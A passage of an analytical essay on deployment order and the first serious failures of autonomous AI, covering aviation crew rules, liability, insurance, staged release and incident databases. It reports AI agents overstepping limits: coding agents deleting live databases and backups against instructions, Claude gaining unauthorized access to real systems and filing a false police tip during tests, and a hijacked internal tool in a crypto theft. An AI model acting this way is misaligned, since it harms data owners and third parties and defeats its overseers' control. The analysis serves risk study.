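Airlines have removed people from cockpits before. In the 1950s, crews often included a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator as well as two pilots, and technology gradually made those three jobs redundant (Whitley, 2022, *Airlines want you to get comfortable with flying without a co-pilot*). Airbus and Dassault then proposed letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other rests (Aviación al Día, 2023, *European regulator rules out single pilot flying by 2030*). The autopilot already does most of the flying during the cruise, so the proposal would mainly remove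 the second pilot, who checks the one supervising the autopilot.

Long flights carry extra pilots so that the crew can rest in turns. If two pilots could do the work of three, an airline would save a third of the cockpit pay on those flights. But Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, expected no economic benefit unless European limits on working hours also changed. Because the savings were less certain than the manufacturers' interest suggests, this is a weaker example of safety prevailing over savings.

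### What the second pilot does

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, requires reduced-crew flights to be at least as safe as flights with two pilots at the controls. Fatal accidents are too rare to test this directly. Airlines worldwide had seven fatal accidents in about 40 million flights in 2024. By the 3/*n* rule, showing that a new arrangement was no worse would take about 17 million flights without a fatal accident.

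Rutten and colleagues examined what the second pilot contributes and whether anything could replace that contribution. They drew on studies of pilots' health and sleep, a survey, and experiments in Airbus A320 and A350 simulators.

One of the second pilot's jobs is to notice when the other pilot falls ill. In an earlier simulation study, noticing took 90 seconds on average. Sensors that track the eyes, heart or brain were less accurate than a colleague, especially when a pilot was only partly incapacitated.

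A resting pilot also can't take over at once, because grogginess after waking can last up to 35 minutes. The project's own experiment found no effect of grogginess on performance, but it had few participants. If the cabin loses pressure suddenly at 35,000 feet, people can still act effectively for about 15 to 30 seconds. The resting pilot would have to wake up, understand the danger and put on a mask in that time.

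A pilot flying alone has nobody to catch mistakes. In one simulated emergency, the pilot chose the wrong airport to divert to, and the crew corrected the error only after the other pilot came back. Toilet breaks were also a problem, because the solo periods in the experiments lasted 150 minutes and healthy pilots use the toilet slightly more often than that.

EASA concluded that, with current cockpits, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that flying with one fewer pilot would be equally safe. Manufacturers hadn't given the researchers details of several systems that were supposed to compensate for the missing pilot. The proposal's supporters had to prove equal safety, so it failed even though nothing in EASA's conclusion proved that the flights would be more dangerous.

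Unlike a fatality rate, this approach provides a standard that evidence can meet before deployment. A manufacturer can test in a simulator whether its sensors detect a pilot's illness within 90 seconds. Passing every such test still wouldn't guarantee equal safety, since a second pilot may also help in ways that nobody has listed.

In January 2025, EASA postponed its decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030, according to *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (Goytia, 2025). EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) now lists the rulemaking project as on hold, under a new title about "smart cockpits." The agency wants to see the new technology work with two pilots before it considers removing one.

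### Who has to approve

Three things help keep labor savings from deciding when aviation deploys autonomous AI. One agency certifies aircraft designs for the whole European Union and drafts the crew rules. Existing two-pilot flights provide a known benchmark for safety. Crews, controllers and mechanics must report many incidents that hurt nobody, generally within 72 hours, which can expose a danger before it kills anyone, and European law limits punishment for honest mistakes.

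| Use | Who decides that a person can leave | Benchmark | Failures that someone must report |
|---|---|---|---|
| European airliners | Aviation regulators | At least as safe as two pilots | Accidents and many lesser incidents |
| Driverless trucks in Texas | The state, largely on the company's own certification | No maximum crash rate | Crashes |
| American trading programs | The broker | Loss limits, mostly set by the broker | System failures at exchanges |
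| Prescription renewals in Utah | The state | 250 renewals per group of medicines, plus state approval | Safety incidents |
| AI agents doing office work | Usually the firm | Whatever the firm chooses | Usually none |

A firm that needs prior approval has to wait until the evidence of safety satisfies someone else, even if the firm would bear none of the harm from deployment. Without that requirement, it can deploy whenever the savings exceed its own costs and its share of the harm.

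The regulator may still depend on the firm for that evidence. Boeing wanted to spare airlines the cost of simulator training for the 737 MAX, and its employees misled the American regulator about software that could push the plane's nose down. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. The hope of saving on training helped weaken the approval process.

Requiring approval can also delay useful systems. In the earlier two-domain example, domain A would save 100 and cause 20 of harm each year, so a five-year wait for approval would give up 500 in savings to avoid 100 of harm. Regulators have reason to err toward delay, because the public blames them for a crash they allowed but rarely notices the benefits lost when they keep a system out.

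Requiring proof of safety may even prevent anyone from collecting it, if the only convincing evidence comes from the use that the regulator forbids. EASA's plan to gather experience with two pilots on board partly avoids this problem. Those flights can show how often the new equipment fails, but not how a pilot behaves after two hours alone.

Approvals also need enforcement. *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization* (Godlewski, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the American regulator withdrew permission to fly certain Cessna Citation jets with one pilot, citing safety and widespread noncompliance with the conditions. The exemption had lasted 40 years and covered about 1,250 aircraft, according to *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500* (Comoglio, 2026). A regulator can withdraw an approval, but until it does, conditions that many pilots ignore offer little protection.

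A general approval agency for AI would find it hard to copy aviation's benchmark. "At least as safe as two pilots" describes one job in one kind of vehicle, while a single AI agent may both book travel and move money. Even within aviation, EASA is moving toward separate AI requirements for different domains, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026).

### Making firms pay afterward

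Liability lets a firm deploy without permission but makes it pay for the damage. It raises the internalized share of harm, *θ*, and leaves the firm to decide how much testing is worthwhile. Roughly,

*θ* = *p* × *s*

where *p* is the share of the harm that leads to a successful claim and *s* is the share of those claims that the firm can pay. If half of the harm leads to successful claims and the firm can pay 60% of what it owes, *θ* is 0.3.

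*Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) compares liability with advance restrictions when nobody yet knows whether a new technology is harmful. Liability does better in many scenarios. A ban stops harmless uses along with harmful ones, whereas a firm that expects to pay for damage will weigh how likely damage is against the benefits of each use. Firms also often know more about their own systems than a regulator does.

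That argument holds only if *θ* is high. In Gans's model, using a technology in the second period settles any remaining doubt about whether it does harm. In practice, victims may never find out whether the technology caused their harm. When an agent makes a bad payment, the cause could be the AI model, a tool made by another company, the firm's instructions or a forged invoice. Slow harm from a medicine, like the bone loss described earlier, may never lead to a claim.

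Courts could correct for missed claims by raising damages. If only a quarter of the harm leads to a successful claim, awards of four times the harm would restore the right incentive. But a court rarely knows how many victims never sued, and larger awards bankrupt more firms.

Lawmakers can make claims easier to win. Airlines must compensate the families of passengers who die in accidents on international flights, up to a set amount, even if the airline did nothing wrong. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, courts can presume that a product was defective or that the defect caused the injury. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, so it wouldn't help a company whose AI agent emptied its bank account.

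Liability does little to deter a firm that can't pay damages. The federal minimum liability cover for most American interstate trucking companies is $750,000, an amount set in the 1980s. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at more than $13 million. A carrier with the minimum cover and no other assets would therefore bear less than 6% of the cost of a death.

### Insurers without loss records

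Compulsory insurance can close part of that gap. A small firm that could avoid paying for a disaster by going bankrupt has to pay a premium every year instead. Insurance also gives firms a reason to collect safety evidence, because a firm that can prove its system is safe should pay less.

Suppose a failure would cost $10 million, and an insurer thinks a system is equally likely to fail once in 1,000 years or once in 100. The expected yearly loss is $10,000 in the first case and $100,000 in the second, so the insurer would charge at least the average, $55,000. A firm that could prove its system fails only once in 1,000 years would save $45,000 a year, so it would be willing to pay for a $30,000 test.

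The test has to persuade the insurer, however, and insurers have few past losses against which to judge it. They also risk many customers having losses at once. If 10,000 customers each have a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of a $1 million loss, the insurer will pay $10 million a year on average. When the failures are independent, it will rarely pay more than $20 million in a year. If all the customers use the same AI model and a single fault affects everyone, the average is still $10 million, but the insurer has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of owing $10 billion, which few insurers could survive.

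Some insurers have responded by refusing to cover AI. Since January 2026, insurers have been able to exclude generative AI from general liability policies using standard wording from Verisk, which drafts policy forms for much of the American industry. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for any use of AI, intended for several other kinds of liability policy.

Other companies saw a market for insuring AI. In 2025, insurers at Lloyd's of London began to cover losses from malfunctioning AI through a company called Armilla. Its policy pays when a system performs worse than it did in an initial assessment, so someone has to measure its performance before the cover starts. Another startup, AIUC, launched that year to combine insurance for AI agents with audits against a safety standard it had developed.

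The effect of an insurance exclusion depends on a firm's assets. A wealthy firm that loses its cover must bear the full cost of any claim and may wait for better evidence. A firm with few assets saves the premium and can deploy anyway, unless the law requires insurance. Where it does, a lack of willing insurers would effectively ban even a safe system.

### Unions and safety

Unions can reduce the savings from automation. If a contract requires an airline to keep paying pilots it no longer needs, removing them from the cockpit doesn't lower its wage bill. Unions can also press regulators to demand more proof of safety, and their members often see dangers that managers miss.

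In December 2026 the International Transport Workers' Federation joined the pilots' campaign against reduced crews. Its announcement, *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*, calls the manufacturers' proposals "cost-cutting dressed up as progress" and argues that two pilots check each other's work and share the load in an emergency. EASA's study supports those arguments.

But the unions oppose smaller crews regardless of the study. In October 2024, the ITF's members adopted a resolution directing the federation to oppose the current proposal and any future cut in crew requirements, even if evidence showed that a new cockpit was safer with one pilot.

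The main American pilots' union was wrong about crew size before, when it argued around 1980 that new airliners needed three people in the cockpit. A presidential task force concluded in 1981 that two were enough, and two-person crews became standard while flying grew much safer. That doesn't show that one would be enough, because a single pilot would lose the colleague who checks them in a two-person crew.

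Even when unions are right about safety, they are not necessarily strongest where automation is most dangerous. Dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts ratified a contract in 2025 that bars fully automated equipment, although operators can fence off a port and control nearly everything that moves inside it. Office workers whose employers let AI agents make payments often have no union. If unions decided the order of deployment, autonomous AI would go first to places where workers are poorly organized, whether or not anyone had shown it was safe there.

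### Dates, stages and reports

Some proposals would change the order directly. Acemoglu and Lensman's rule, described earlier, would let the less harmful sectors adopt a technology freely and bar the riskiest ones from using it until a set date. The rule is simple to enforce if sectors have clear boundaries, but general-purpose agents blur them.

A fixed date also arrives whether or not anyone has learned more about the danger, and a regulator could keep out a system shown to be safe before then. Waiting helps most if lessons from permitted sectors apply to the barred ones, or if researchers can study the danger without deploying the system.

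Staged release ties each expansion to what has already happened. Suppose a system has completed *n* miles or tasks without a serious failure. By the 3/*n* rule, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. If society will accept at most *T* expected failures in the next stage, even at that rate, the stage should be no longer than

*m* = *nT* / 3

When *T* is 3, each stage can add as much experience as the system already has. A truck developer that began with a million clean miles could reach the 188 million needed to match human drivers' fatal crash rate in eight stages. When *T* is 0.3, each stage can add only a tenth of the existing experience, and reaching the same goal takes 55 stages. A stricter limit protects the public early on but may slow the deployment of a good system for years.

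The rule assumes the worst plausible rate, so actual harm would usually be much lower. A serious failure should stop the expansion until investigators find the cause. Regulators would also have to decide how much experience from before a software update still counts after it.

Staged release lets firms deploy AI early in costly work, but only on a small scale. It is therefore better suited than a ban to domains where savings are large and evidence of safety must come from use. Someone outside the firm still needs to set *T*, because a firm that bears a tenth of the harm would set it higher than society would.

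Compulsory reporting changes the order more slowly. It gives regulators evidence for the next stage, helps victims trace causes and supplies insurers with the loss records they lack. The reports need to include how much each system was used, so that regulators can calculate failure rates.

Existing rules leave large gaps. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced AI models to report critical safety incidents, generally within 15 days. The law is aimed at catastrophes, such as an event that causes more than $1 billion in damage, so a trading loss the size of Knight Capital's would fall outside it. It also places no general duty to report failures on firms that use agents but don't develop the underlying models.

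### The case against early restriction

All of these proposals accept some delay, and Gans uses a two-period model to show when delay is a mistake. A technology yields a benefit *b* in each period, but with probability *μ* it is harmful and also causes damage *d*, which is larger than *b*. Using it everywhere in the first period reveals whether it is harmful, and if it is, society can stop using it.

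Full adoption therefore yields *b* − *μd* in the first period. In the second, society gets *b* if the technology is harmless and nothing if it has stopped using it. If *β* is the weight society gives to the second period, adopting at once is worthwhile when

*μ* < (1 + *β*)*b* / (*d* + *βb*)

(The January 2024 draft prints a minus sign in the denominator, but its payoffs give a plus.) Suppose *b* is 100, *d* is 300 and *β* is 0.9. If early use taught society nothing, adoption would be worthwhile only if the chance of harm were below 33%. Because society can learn from early use and stop, the limit rises to 49%. A ban at a 40% chance of harm would therefore lose more than it saved.

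If society can't stop using AI once it has adopted it, early use becomes much less attractive. Full adoption at the start is then best only when the chance of harm is below 21%. Between 21% and 33%, starting with partial adoption is better, which supports staged release.

Gans's case for early use also depends on noticing the harm. If full use in the first period had only a 10% chance of revealing it, the limit for a reversible technology would fall from 49% to about 34%, barely above the limit if society learned nothing. Rare truck crashes and slow damage from medicines could easily go unnoticed throughout that period. Compulsory reporting would raise the chance of noticing harm, which would strengthen the argument for early use and also help regulators restrict dangerous systems.

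Restricting a technology could also stop it from becoming good enough to justify its harm. In Gans's model of innovation, suppose each research advance adds 100 to a technology's benefit and its harm is 150. After one advance society should abandon it, but after two it yields a net gain of 50. Assigning more researchers to the harmful technology may therefore be better than moving them to an alternative. This result holds in the main version of the model because the harm stays fixed as the technology improves. In Acemoglu and Lensman's main model, the damage grows with the technology's abilities, so a second advance could leave society worse off.

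Reversing a deployment requires people who can take the work back. If a trucking company has dismissed its drivers or a clinic no longer has enough doctors to review prescriptions, stopping the AI could interrupt deliveries or leave patients without medicine. Regulators could require firms to keep enough trained staff to resume the work, but paying them would use up part of the savings.

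## Where are the first serious failures of autonomous AI likely to occur?

A domain that adopts autonomous AI early has more time in which to fail, but a domain that adopts it later can still fail first if its systems act far more often. The number of serious failures to expect per day in a domain is

*r* = *n* × *q*

where *n* is the number of unsupervised actions per day and *q* is the chance that any one of them goes seriously wrong.

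Suppose failures arrive independently and at constant rates. A domain with rate *r* then gets through *t* days without a failure with probability *e*⁻ʳᵗ. Domain *i* comes first if it fails at a moment when no domain has failed yet. Adding up the chances of this over all moments gives

*P*(*i* first) = *rᵢ* / (*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *rₖ*)

The figures in this example are invented.

| | Software | Medicine | Freight |
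|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised actions per day | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Chance that an action goes seriously wrong | 1 in 10 million | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| Serious failures per day | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Chance of failing first | 83.3% | 8.3% | 8.3% |

An action in medicine or freight is ten times as likely to cause a serious failure as one in software, but AI takes a hundred times as many actions in software, so the first serious failure will probably happen there. At these rates, a serious failure would happen somewhere about every eight days, so the rates are surely too high. Dividing all three by a thousand would lengthen the wait without changing each field's chance of having the first failure.

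If a failure in medicine or freight does 50 times as much damage as one in software, those two domains account for 91% of the expected harm. A regulator who focused on whichever domain failed first would probably overlook most of that harm.

### Changing one assumption

Nobody has measured *q* for software agents. The next table varies it and leaves everything else in the example alone.

| Chance that a software action goes seriously wrong | Chance that software fails first | Share of expected harm in medicine and freight |
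|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 98% | 50% |
| 1 in 10 million | 83% | 91% |
| 1 in 100 million | 33% | 99% |
| 1 in a billion | 5% | 99.9% |

The likelihood that the first serious failure will be in software goes from near certainty to a slim chance as one unknown number changes. Medicine and freight together account for at least half of the expected harm in every row, so in this example it's easier to predict where the harm will occur than where the first failure will.

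Deployment order also affects where the first failure occurs. If medicine and freight started 30 days before software, there would be a 45% chance that one of them failed before software began. Software would still fail first 46% of the time.

The formula also assumes that failures are independent, which may be wrong for agents that share a model. Stein points out that a fault in a widely used model affects every agent built on it. Suppose each faulty software update causes failures at ten companies at once. Software still averages one failure every ten days, but a batch of ten arrives only every hundred days on average, so the chance that software fails first drops from 83% to 33%.

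### Older automation

If any automated system counts, the first serious failures happened decades ago. Between 1985 and 1987, a computer-controlled radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses, and several of them died. Its designers had replaced the hardware safety locks of earlier models with software, which saved money on equipment rather than wages.

In 2012 Knight Capital's trading router lost the firm more than $460 million. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver wasn't watching the road. The Uber death fits the labor savings explanation better than Knight's loss does, because Uber hoped eventually to save drivers' pay, although it was still paying someone to sit in the car.

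None of these systems was an AI agent. The Therac-25 and Knight's router followed fixed rules, and Uber's car used AI to recognize objects but could do nothing except drive. They are still useful evidence about which kinds of work can go badly wrong when no one steps in, but not about which domain will produce the first serious failure by an agent, because agents do different work.

### Agents that deleted live data

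*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 public records of failures, attacks, security flaws and experiments involving AI agents and autonomous machines, up to September 2026. It counts harm as real only if someone suffered a consequence. Its totals can be used to compare generative AI, such as coding agents, with autonomous machines in the physical world.

| Cases in which the system itself acted | Physical machines | Generative AI |
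|---|---|---|
| Failures with no attacker | 44 | 38 |
| Of those, with real harm | 43 | 34 |
| Attacks and attempted attacks | 0 | 56 |
| Of those, with real harm | 0 | 44 |

Much of this harm was too small or too easy to repair to count as serious here. The registry doesn't sort its records by industry, so it can't show directly whether failures are more common in expensive work.

Several of the best-known failures with no attacker involve coding agents that deleted live data. In July 2025, an agent on the programming platform Replit reportedly deleted a company's live database after being told repeatedly not to change anything. In April 2026, an agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The deletion took nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and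 Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

An AI agent deleted PocketOS's database, but the company's cloud provider also failed. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the provider allowed one command to erase the backups along with the database. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"* reports that PocketOS eventually got the data back, but warns that some details of the story came from the chatbot itself. Because the loss was reversible, this wasn't a serious failure, though it could easily have become one.

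Later cases may have been worse. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes one from September 2026. In October, an unsupervised agent reportedly erased the finished edit of a television season weeks before its release, destroying months of work, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*. If nobody can restore the edit, this could be the first serious failure that an AI agent caused without an attacker's involvement.

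The agents in these cases failed by deleting things, which test suites aren't designed to prevent, rather than by writing code that didn't work. So although software is one of the easier fields to check, these cases may not count against the prediction about failures as much as they seem to. The difficulty of checking may vary more between tasks within software than between software and other fields.

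Administrative work can also put sensitive data at risk. Stein mentions agents whose mistakes exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records. The exposure can't be undone, but the agents failed at handling data rather than treating patients, so even if the failure is counted under medicine, it is little evidence about the safety of AI doctors.

### Failures where nobody had deployed an agent

Some failures happened while AI companies were testing or using their own models. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which its model Claude ran commands on someone else's server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website and obtained data that the owner had restricted. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact.

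In one of the incidents, on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website to say that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had set the small model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the site's tip system marked the message as spam and never forwarded it to the police, who learned of it from Anthropic 81 days later. TechRadar's *Anthropic's AI submitted a false tip-off about an unsolved murder* reports that the police called the episode unacceptable. Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*).

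Labor savings explain little here, because nobody had decided to let AI send tips to the police and no wages were at stake. An agent with a web browser can fail in a domain where no firm has deployed one, so we can't fully predict where failures will occur from the order in which firms deploy agents across domains.

Anthropic's tests also produced more serious incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. Claude had been told it was in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had left it connected to the internet. OpenAI has also disclosed that its models reached real systems during testing, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

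These four cases show that *q* is hard to estimate even with complete records. Anthropic found the first three by searching about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, or one incident per 47,000 transcripts. After finding the fourth, it searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others as severe, leaving four incidents in total, or one per 120 million. The second rate is about 2,500 times lower, mainly because Claude had little or no opportunity to do the same thing in most of the added transcripts.

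### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, almost 14 times what Knight Capital lost. Binance says the attackers used a fake job interview, a tampered developer tool and one of its internal AI tools (Constantin, 2026, *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*). The exchange has since rebuilt systems and canceled credentials connected to the affected engineers, according to Cabral (2026) in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used*.

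Experts disagree about how much AI mattered in the Binance theft. Constantin's *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* (2026) reports that the FBI blamed North Korea and that security experts believe North Korean hackers use AI to research their targets and deceive people. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the security executive Ori Segal argues that the exchange's own AI tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI.

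Both views could be right, and neither settles whether the theft was a serious failure of autonomous AI. It was one if the hijacked tool took an action by itself that the theft depended on. If the attackers only used the tool as they might have used a stolen laptop, or could have succeeded without it, this was an ordinary theft. If it does count, it is the largest failure of an AI agent so far, and it happened in finance, where output is hard to verify. But nothing public indicates that Binance had introduced the tool to replace expensive staff.

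Attacks also break the failure-rate formula's assumption that agents fail more often when they act more often. Accidents fit that assumption because they can happen on any action, but attackers look for the agent with the most valuable access. An agent that acts a hundred times a day with access to billions of dollars is a better target than one that edits a million test files. In Kumar and colleagues' registry, attacks account for more of the harmful generative AI cases than the systems' own mistakes do. Finance may therefore see the worst losses from agents even if it uses relatively few of them.

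### What incident databases miss

Counts of agent failures depend heavily on who is counting. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* lists 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker, five times as many as Kumar and colleagues have for generative AI. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) began with 3,754 records from the two main public repositories and kept 695 in which something went wrong between an agent and the people who used or met it. Cyera sells protection against such damage, and Kumar and colleagues' employer sells security products for agents, so both have an interest in drawing attention to the subject.

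The larger databases rely mostly on news reports. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compared 1,901 incidents with companies' official filings, notes that this skews them toward large, English-speaking companies. OpenAI is linked to more incidents than any company that files with the SEC except Alphabet, Google's owner. That could be because its products are dangerous, or because hundreds of millions of people use them and journalists often write about them.

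Reporting bias can also change over time. More public interest in AI leads to more reports, while familiarity makes each incident less newsworthy. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that underreporting is probably the larger problem. If so, failures could be increasing even if the number of reported incidents stays flat.

Even within one database, the way cases came to light can create a misleading pattern. Among Kumar and colleagues' cases in which generative AI acted, 54% of those involving fully autonomous systems did real harm, compared with 8% of those involving assistants. This gap is weak evidence that autonomy is dangerous, because 76 of the 83 assistant cases are security flaws or demonstrations that researchers published, usually before anyone was hurt. Among actual attacks and accidents, the rates were similar, with harm in six of seven assistant cases and 30 of 33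 fully autonomous ones.

Counts of failures by sector would have the same weakness. A bad prescription that a hospital quietly corrects doesn't appear in a news database, while a startup founder who loses company data may post about it the same day. Software could therefore account for most publicly reported failures even if medicine had more failures overall.

New laws may not help outsiders learn much about AI incidents. The European Union's AI Act requires some providers and deployers to report serious incidents, but authorities don't have to combine or publish the reports, according to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026). New York's law, which takes effect in 2027, applies only to a handful of developers and doesn't require public disclosure either.

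### The first failure, the first one noticed and the worst

Truck crashes are hard to miss, but if an AI renews a heart drug that a patient should have stopped taking, the patient may have a stroke that looks like any other.

Suppose 2% of patients on a drug have a stroke each year, and AI errors raise that rate by a twentieth. Among 10,000 patients, doctors would see about 210 strokes instead of 200. Chance moves the total by about 14 in a typical year, so nobody would notice the increase. To detect it at two standard deviations, researchers would need about 80,000 patients, even if they knew the normal rate exactly.

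Checking individual cases can find errors sooner, but only if enough cases are checked. In the last phase of Utah's pilot, doctors review a sample of 5% to 10% of the AI's renewals. If the AI sent 10,000 renewals and made about ten serious errors, that sample would contain none of the errors 37% to 61% of the time.

To predict which domain will have the first failure that people notice, we should multiply each domain's failure rate by the chance that someone recognizes the failure and its cause. In the original example, suppose people recognize every failure in software and freight but only a tenth of those in medicine. Freight is then ten times as likely as medicine to have the first failure that anyone notices, even though the two are equally likely to fail first.

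Software failures can go unnoticed too. The fourth of Anthropic's security incidents happened in January 2026, but the company didn't find it until August, after it had disclosed the other three. Although Anthropic kept the transcripts and was looking for such cases, the first incident it discovered was not the first to occur.

The worst failure may come from yet another domain. At the example's rates, software would have about 37 serious failures in a year, and medicine and freight about seven combined. If each of those seven did 50 times as much damage as a software failure, the worst failure of the year would almost certainly be one of them. But the damage from real failures varies much more than this example assumes. Most deleted databases have backups, but deleting a payment system's only records could do more damage than any single truck crash.

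### Harm from consumer chatbots

Several of the best-known deaths linked to AI involve chatbots that people used at home. Families have filed lawsuits alleging that chatbots without adequate safeguards contributed to suicides, often of teenagers. These chatbots talked to users but took no action outside the conversation, so the deaths don't count as failures of autonomous AI as defined here.

The chatbot cases still matter as a counterexample to the theory that autonomous AI is dangerous only where wages are high. The companies wanted users and subscriptions, and weren't trying to replace paid workers whom these users would otherwise have talked to. Some people do use chatbots instead of a therapist, but this saves the user a fee and saves the company no wages. The safety of such conversations is hard to verify because harm can build up over thousands of messages.

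Mengesha and colleagues roughly estimated how this harm has changed, based on how often chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, when Americans sought support.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicidal thoughts or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% |

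Mengesha and colleagues estimate that harmful responses increased even though chatbots became safer per conversation, because use grew faster than safety improved. The estimate depends on applying OpenAI's figures about its own users and models to every chatbot. Their uncertainty analysis gives only a 59% probability that use rose while harm per conversation fell.

A search of the OECD's incident monitor, which draws on news reports, found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and general stories, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. Neither count is strong evidence about what happens in millions of private conversations.

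Children's use of chatbots raises the same difficulty. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which examined 1,331 incidents involving children, points out that growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produces a single reportable event. As chatbots gain the ability to shop, send messages and use people's accounts, some consumer harms will become failures of autonomous AI, even though no employer is saving on wages.

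### Expectations for 2027 and 2028

The clearest forecast is for freight. If Aurora reaches its target of 200 driverless trucks by the end of 2026 and each covers 225,000 miles in 2027, the fleet will drive 45 million miles that year. At human truck drivers' rate of 1.6 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, the fleet has a 51% chance of being in at least one fatal crash by 31 December 2027. At half that rate, the chance is still 30%. One fatal crash would therefore be weak evidence that the trucks are dangerous, whoever caused it. If the trucks were as safe as human drivers, the chance of four or more fatal crashes would be less than 1%.

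By the end of 2027, there will probably be no confirmed death from a prescription that an AI sent without review. Utah's pilot is small, and doctors have been approving each renewal. Even if that review ends in 2027, the absence of a confirmed death would be weak evidence of safety because such a death would be hard to recognize.

Agents will almost certainly delete more live data in 2027. A stricter test is whether, by the end of that year, an agent that nobody attacked causes a permanent loss of more than $10 million. In finance, the equivalent test is a second theft of more than $100 million that investigators conclude could not have happened without a hijacked agent.

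The explanations for deployment order lead to different expectations about failures by 31 December 2028. The table covers failures in which no attacker was involved and an action by an AI agent or driverless vehicle caused a death, a grave injury or a permanent loss of more than $10 million. It also includes the hypothesis that domains where AI takes more actions will have more failures.

| Hypothesis | Expectation by the end of 2028 | Evidence against it |
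|---|---|---|
| Labor savings | Among work that is hard to check, well-paid work such as specialist medicine fails before badly paid work such as night care | Badly paid or unpaid uses fail first |
| Technical capability | Failures jump within three months of major new models, in cheap and expensive work alike | Failures grow smoothly, or only in expensive work |
| Ease of checking | Most failures are losses of data or money in work with quick checks | Most failures are in work such as medicine and law |
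| Legal permission | Uses that need no approval, such as office software, fail before those that do, such as prescribing | A use that needed approval fails first |
| Number of actions | Software, with about half of agent actions, has at least a quarter of the failures | Software has less than a quarter |

A costly deletion by a coding agent would fit most of these hypotheses, so it would barely distinguish between them. A death caused by an agent monitoring care home residents at night would be more informative. If an agent failed there before any had failed in specialist medicine, that would be evidence against the labor-savings hypothesis. The reverse order would support it, provided that deaths in care homes were as likely to be investigated as deaths in hospitals.
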